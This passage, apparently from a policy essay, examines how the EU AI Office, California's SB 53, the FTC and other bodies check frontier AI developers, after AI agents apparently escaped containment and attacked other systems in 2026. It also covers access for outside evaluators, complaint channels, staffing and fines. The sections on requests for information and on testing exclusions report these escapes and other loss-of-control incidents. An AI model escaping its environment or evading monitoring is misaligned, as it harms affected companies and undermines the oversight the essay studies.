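Before August, access to models depended on the developer's consent. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But voluntary access can be slow, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) shows.

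The Commission can now require providers to give access to their models. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents the official rules, in force since 10 August. They cover how a provider gives access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The law firm Sorainen notes that one way to give access is through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Testers who use an API can't examine the model's internals, and the company may be able to recognise their requests.

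The quality of these evaluations will depend partly on whom the Commission hires. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't let the Commission enter a provider's offices. The Commission does have that power over very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which it is already using to investigate X over the AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). I think this is a serious gap in the AI Act. If a developer describes an excellent monitoring system in writing, officials can't visit unannounced to check whether its researchers have switched the system off.

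### The first requests for information

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer who represents such providers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

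The Commission asked AI developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described these questions in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and it can fine the company if it ignores that too.

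*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. That was an obvious question after OpenAI's agents escaped in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting.

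Sources describe this differently. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU is "investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta also write of an investigation. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "sent Requests for Information" and named no companies. The difference matters because the Commission has a separate, formally opened procedure for cases that may end in a fine, and a company can receive a request for information without being in that procedure.

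Bot Mutiny points out that the October reports describe requests and contain no finding that either company broke the law. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, also mention no finding or fine.

### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could punish a company if its model escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but said that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. Bot Mutiny reports both views and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

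Scannell has the better reading of the Act for unreleased models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the phrase describes planned trials, and nobody planned these attacks. The Commission is more persuasive about what the law should cover, because a developer could otherwise keep its most dangerous models outside the rules by delaying their release.

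The AI Office can put off settling this dispute for a while. It can ask about security, outside evaluators and monitoring regardless of an escape's legal status, because those questions also concern models that developers already offer in the EU. It would need to settle the dispute before fining a company for the escape itself.

It can also get help from the Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can evaluate a model in response to such an alert, among other grounds. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's experts were concerned that leading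 labs have inadequate security and that many incidents may go unreported.

### Who can complain to the AI Office

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the AI Office's three channels for reports from outside.

| Channel | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
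| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Model providers and providers of supervised systems | Yes |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build systems on another firm's model | Breaches by the provider of that model | No |

The evicted tenant couldn't use any of them. According to the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, the complaint tool mainly covers systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same group as the developer. A different company developed the model behind the city's tool, so the tenant would have to complain to a national authority. The AI Office could make this much less confusing by forwarding such complaints.

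The software company could use the downstream channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), to complain that the model's developer broke Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. For example, the developer might have withheld documentation that the company needed to test its tool. Complainants must identify themselves, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but a small company that can't easily switch to another model may still decide that complaining is too risky.

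The European Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it in any official EU language, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It doesn't cover the city's caseworkers, who work for a deployer.

Outside lists of incidents give the AI Office another way to check what developers tell it. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted more than 300 cases of AI "out of control" in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti*. Most of these cases probably don't meet the legal definition of a serious incident, so a lower number of official reports wouldn't prove that companies are hiding anything. The AI Office could still pick the ten worst cases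 and ask the developer in each one why it did or didn't report it.

### Who does the checking

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Virkkunen put the safety team at over 40 and said most of its staff have technical backgrounds. More than 30 companies are answering questions about copyright alone, so the compliance team has roughly one person per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, an increase of about a quarter, but these depend on the 2027 EU budget.

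Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That makes sense for an office with so few staff, though smaller providers might then face little checking unless someone complains.

National authorities will check most high-risk systems, including tools like the city's. EU member states had to name these authorities by August 2025. A year after that deadline, the Commission wrote that effective enforcement would depend on states making sure that the authorities are "properly designated and adequately resourced". This suggests that some states had not yet done so, but the Commission did not say how many had named their authorities or hired enough staff.

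Staffing affects how likely a company is to get caught. In an invented example, a national authority has 10 inspectors who can each check 20 systems a year, and its country has 4,000 high-risk systems. A provider could expect each system to be inspected once every 20 years, unless a high risk score or a complaint prompted an earlier inspection.

### Fines in the EU and California

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

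California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. They apply only to large frontier developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Suppose hiding an incident saves a company $5 million and counts as one violation. Even if the company were certain to be caught and fined the maximum, it would gain $4 million. If the same decision saved €5 million in Europe, the expected cost of a €600 million fine would exceed the saving if the chance of paying it was above about 0.8%.

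This comparison makes the EU look stronger than it may be, because the Commission may never impose the maximum, and fines it is afraid to impose won't deter companies for long. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, arguing that the whole system's credibility depends on penalties.

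Fines may not work on the city. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. Even where fines are allowed, the money would come from the same taxpayers who fund housing benefit, so an order to fix or stop using the tool would probably help tenants more.

### What California and Washington can check

California's weaknesses start with detecting violations, before any fine is considered. SB 53 doesn't let the state's emergency office test models or order audits, so the office depends heavily on what developers file and what others tell it. The law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but mainly employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a cover-up might not be protected. The EU's whistleblower tool is open to a much wider group.

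From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The first summary may contain very little because, according to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold. The office may also have to leave out details that would identify a company. It could make the summary more informative by saying how many reports it received, how many fell below the threshold and how long after each event they arrived.

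The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has stronger tools for getting documents. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for records of safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The FTC can ask a court to enforce such a demand. But its investigation concerns harm to consumers, and an agent that attacks another company may not directly harm consumers.

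The White House has relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. The accord covers more of the industry than any single state could easily reach, and companies can start before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. But a company that cancels an audit would not be breaking the law unless the FTC could show that its promise had misled consumers. The government will learn most from the accord if outsiders choose what to audit and officials receive even the bad results.

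### How 24 countries compare

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published it in November. The report's contributors include employees of AI companies such as Tencent and Alibaba Cloud. Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU's Scientific Panel.

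The report rates each country on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows how many countries have "relatively stable arrangements", meaning one of the top two ratings, on the five indicators closest to reporting and checking. The last two columns roughly apply the same criteria to laws in the EU and the United States, and are not ratings from the report.

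| Indicator | Countries out of 24 | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | State duties for frontier developers |
| Independent verification and compliance review | 10 | The Commission can evaluate models | Voluntary audits; compulsory ones in Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 | Serious incidents only | Gravest incidents in some states; near misses only in voluntary guidance |
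| Registration of AI systems and auditing of their activity | 6 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Inventories of federal uses only |
| Incident response and review afterwards | 10 | No requirement for independent investigations | Voluntary federal practices |

Countries have found it easier to create rules and agencies than to check whether companies obey them. For the indicators on institutions and organisation, 51% of ratings were in the top two levels, compared with 36% for verification and compliance. Only seven countries had stable arrangements for warning other countries about risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, although agents can attack systems in any country.

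High-income countries did better overall, but they made up 13 of the 24, so the sample probably makes the world look better prepared than it is. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating the results as a ranking. A rating based on public information may also reward a country for a reporting law that nobody follows. To see whether the systems work, researchers would need to know how many reports each authority received, how many it checked and how often it found something the company had left out.

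### Companies' objections

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these checks. Test results and details of training data are valuable to competitors, and an outside expert who sees them may later work for one. The EU's implementing rules protect confidential information, and members of the Scientific Panel sign declarations of confidentiality. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from documents they publish, but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. This is sensible because trade secrecy justifies withholding information from competitors and the public, but not from the authority.

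Security is a more serious objection. If a regulator kept copies of model weights and descriptions of every successful escape, criminals and foreign spies would have one more place to attack. When officials test a model through an API, the weights stay with the developer. Inspectors could read the most sensitive records in a secure room at the company and take away only their notes. The AI Office would need the company's consent for that, which is another reason to give it a power of inspection.

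Duplicate demands are costly, mainly for small companies. In an invented example, if five authorities each ask questions that take 500 hours to answer at €150 an hour, the company spends €375,000. A frontier developer would hardly notice that amount, but it could pay several salaries at the company behind the benefits tool.

SB 53 offers a partial solution, because California's emergency office can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Other authorities could likewise accept answers a company already gave elsewhere and ask only for what is missing. This would also give them a new way to check those answers, since a company that told two authorities different things would have to explain why.
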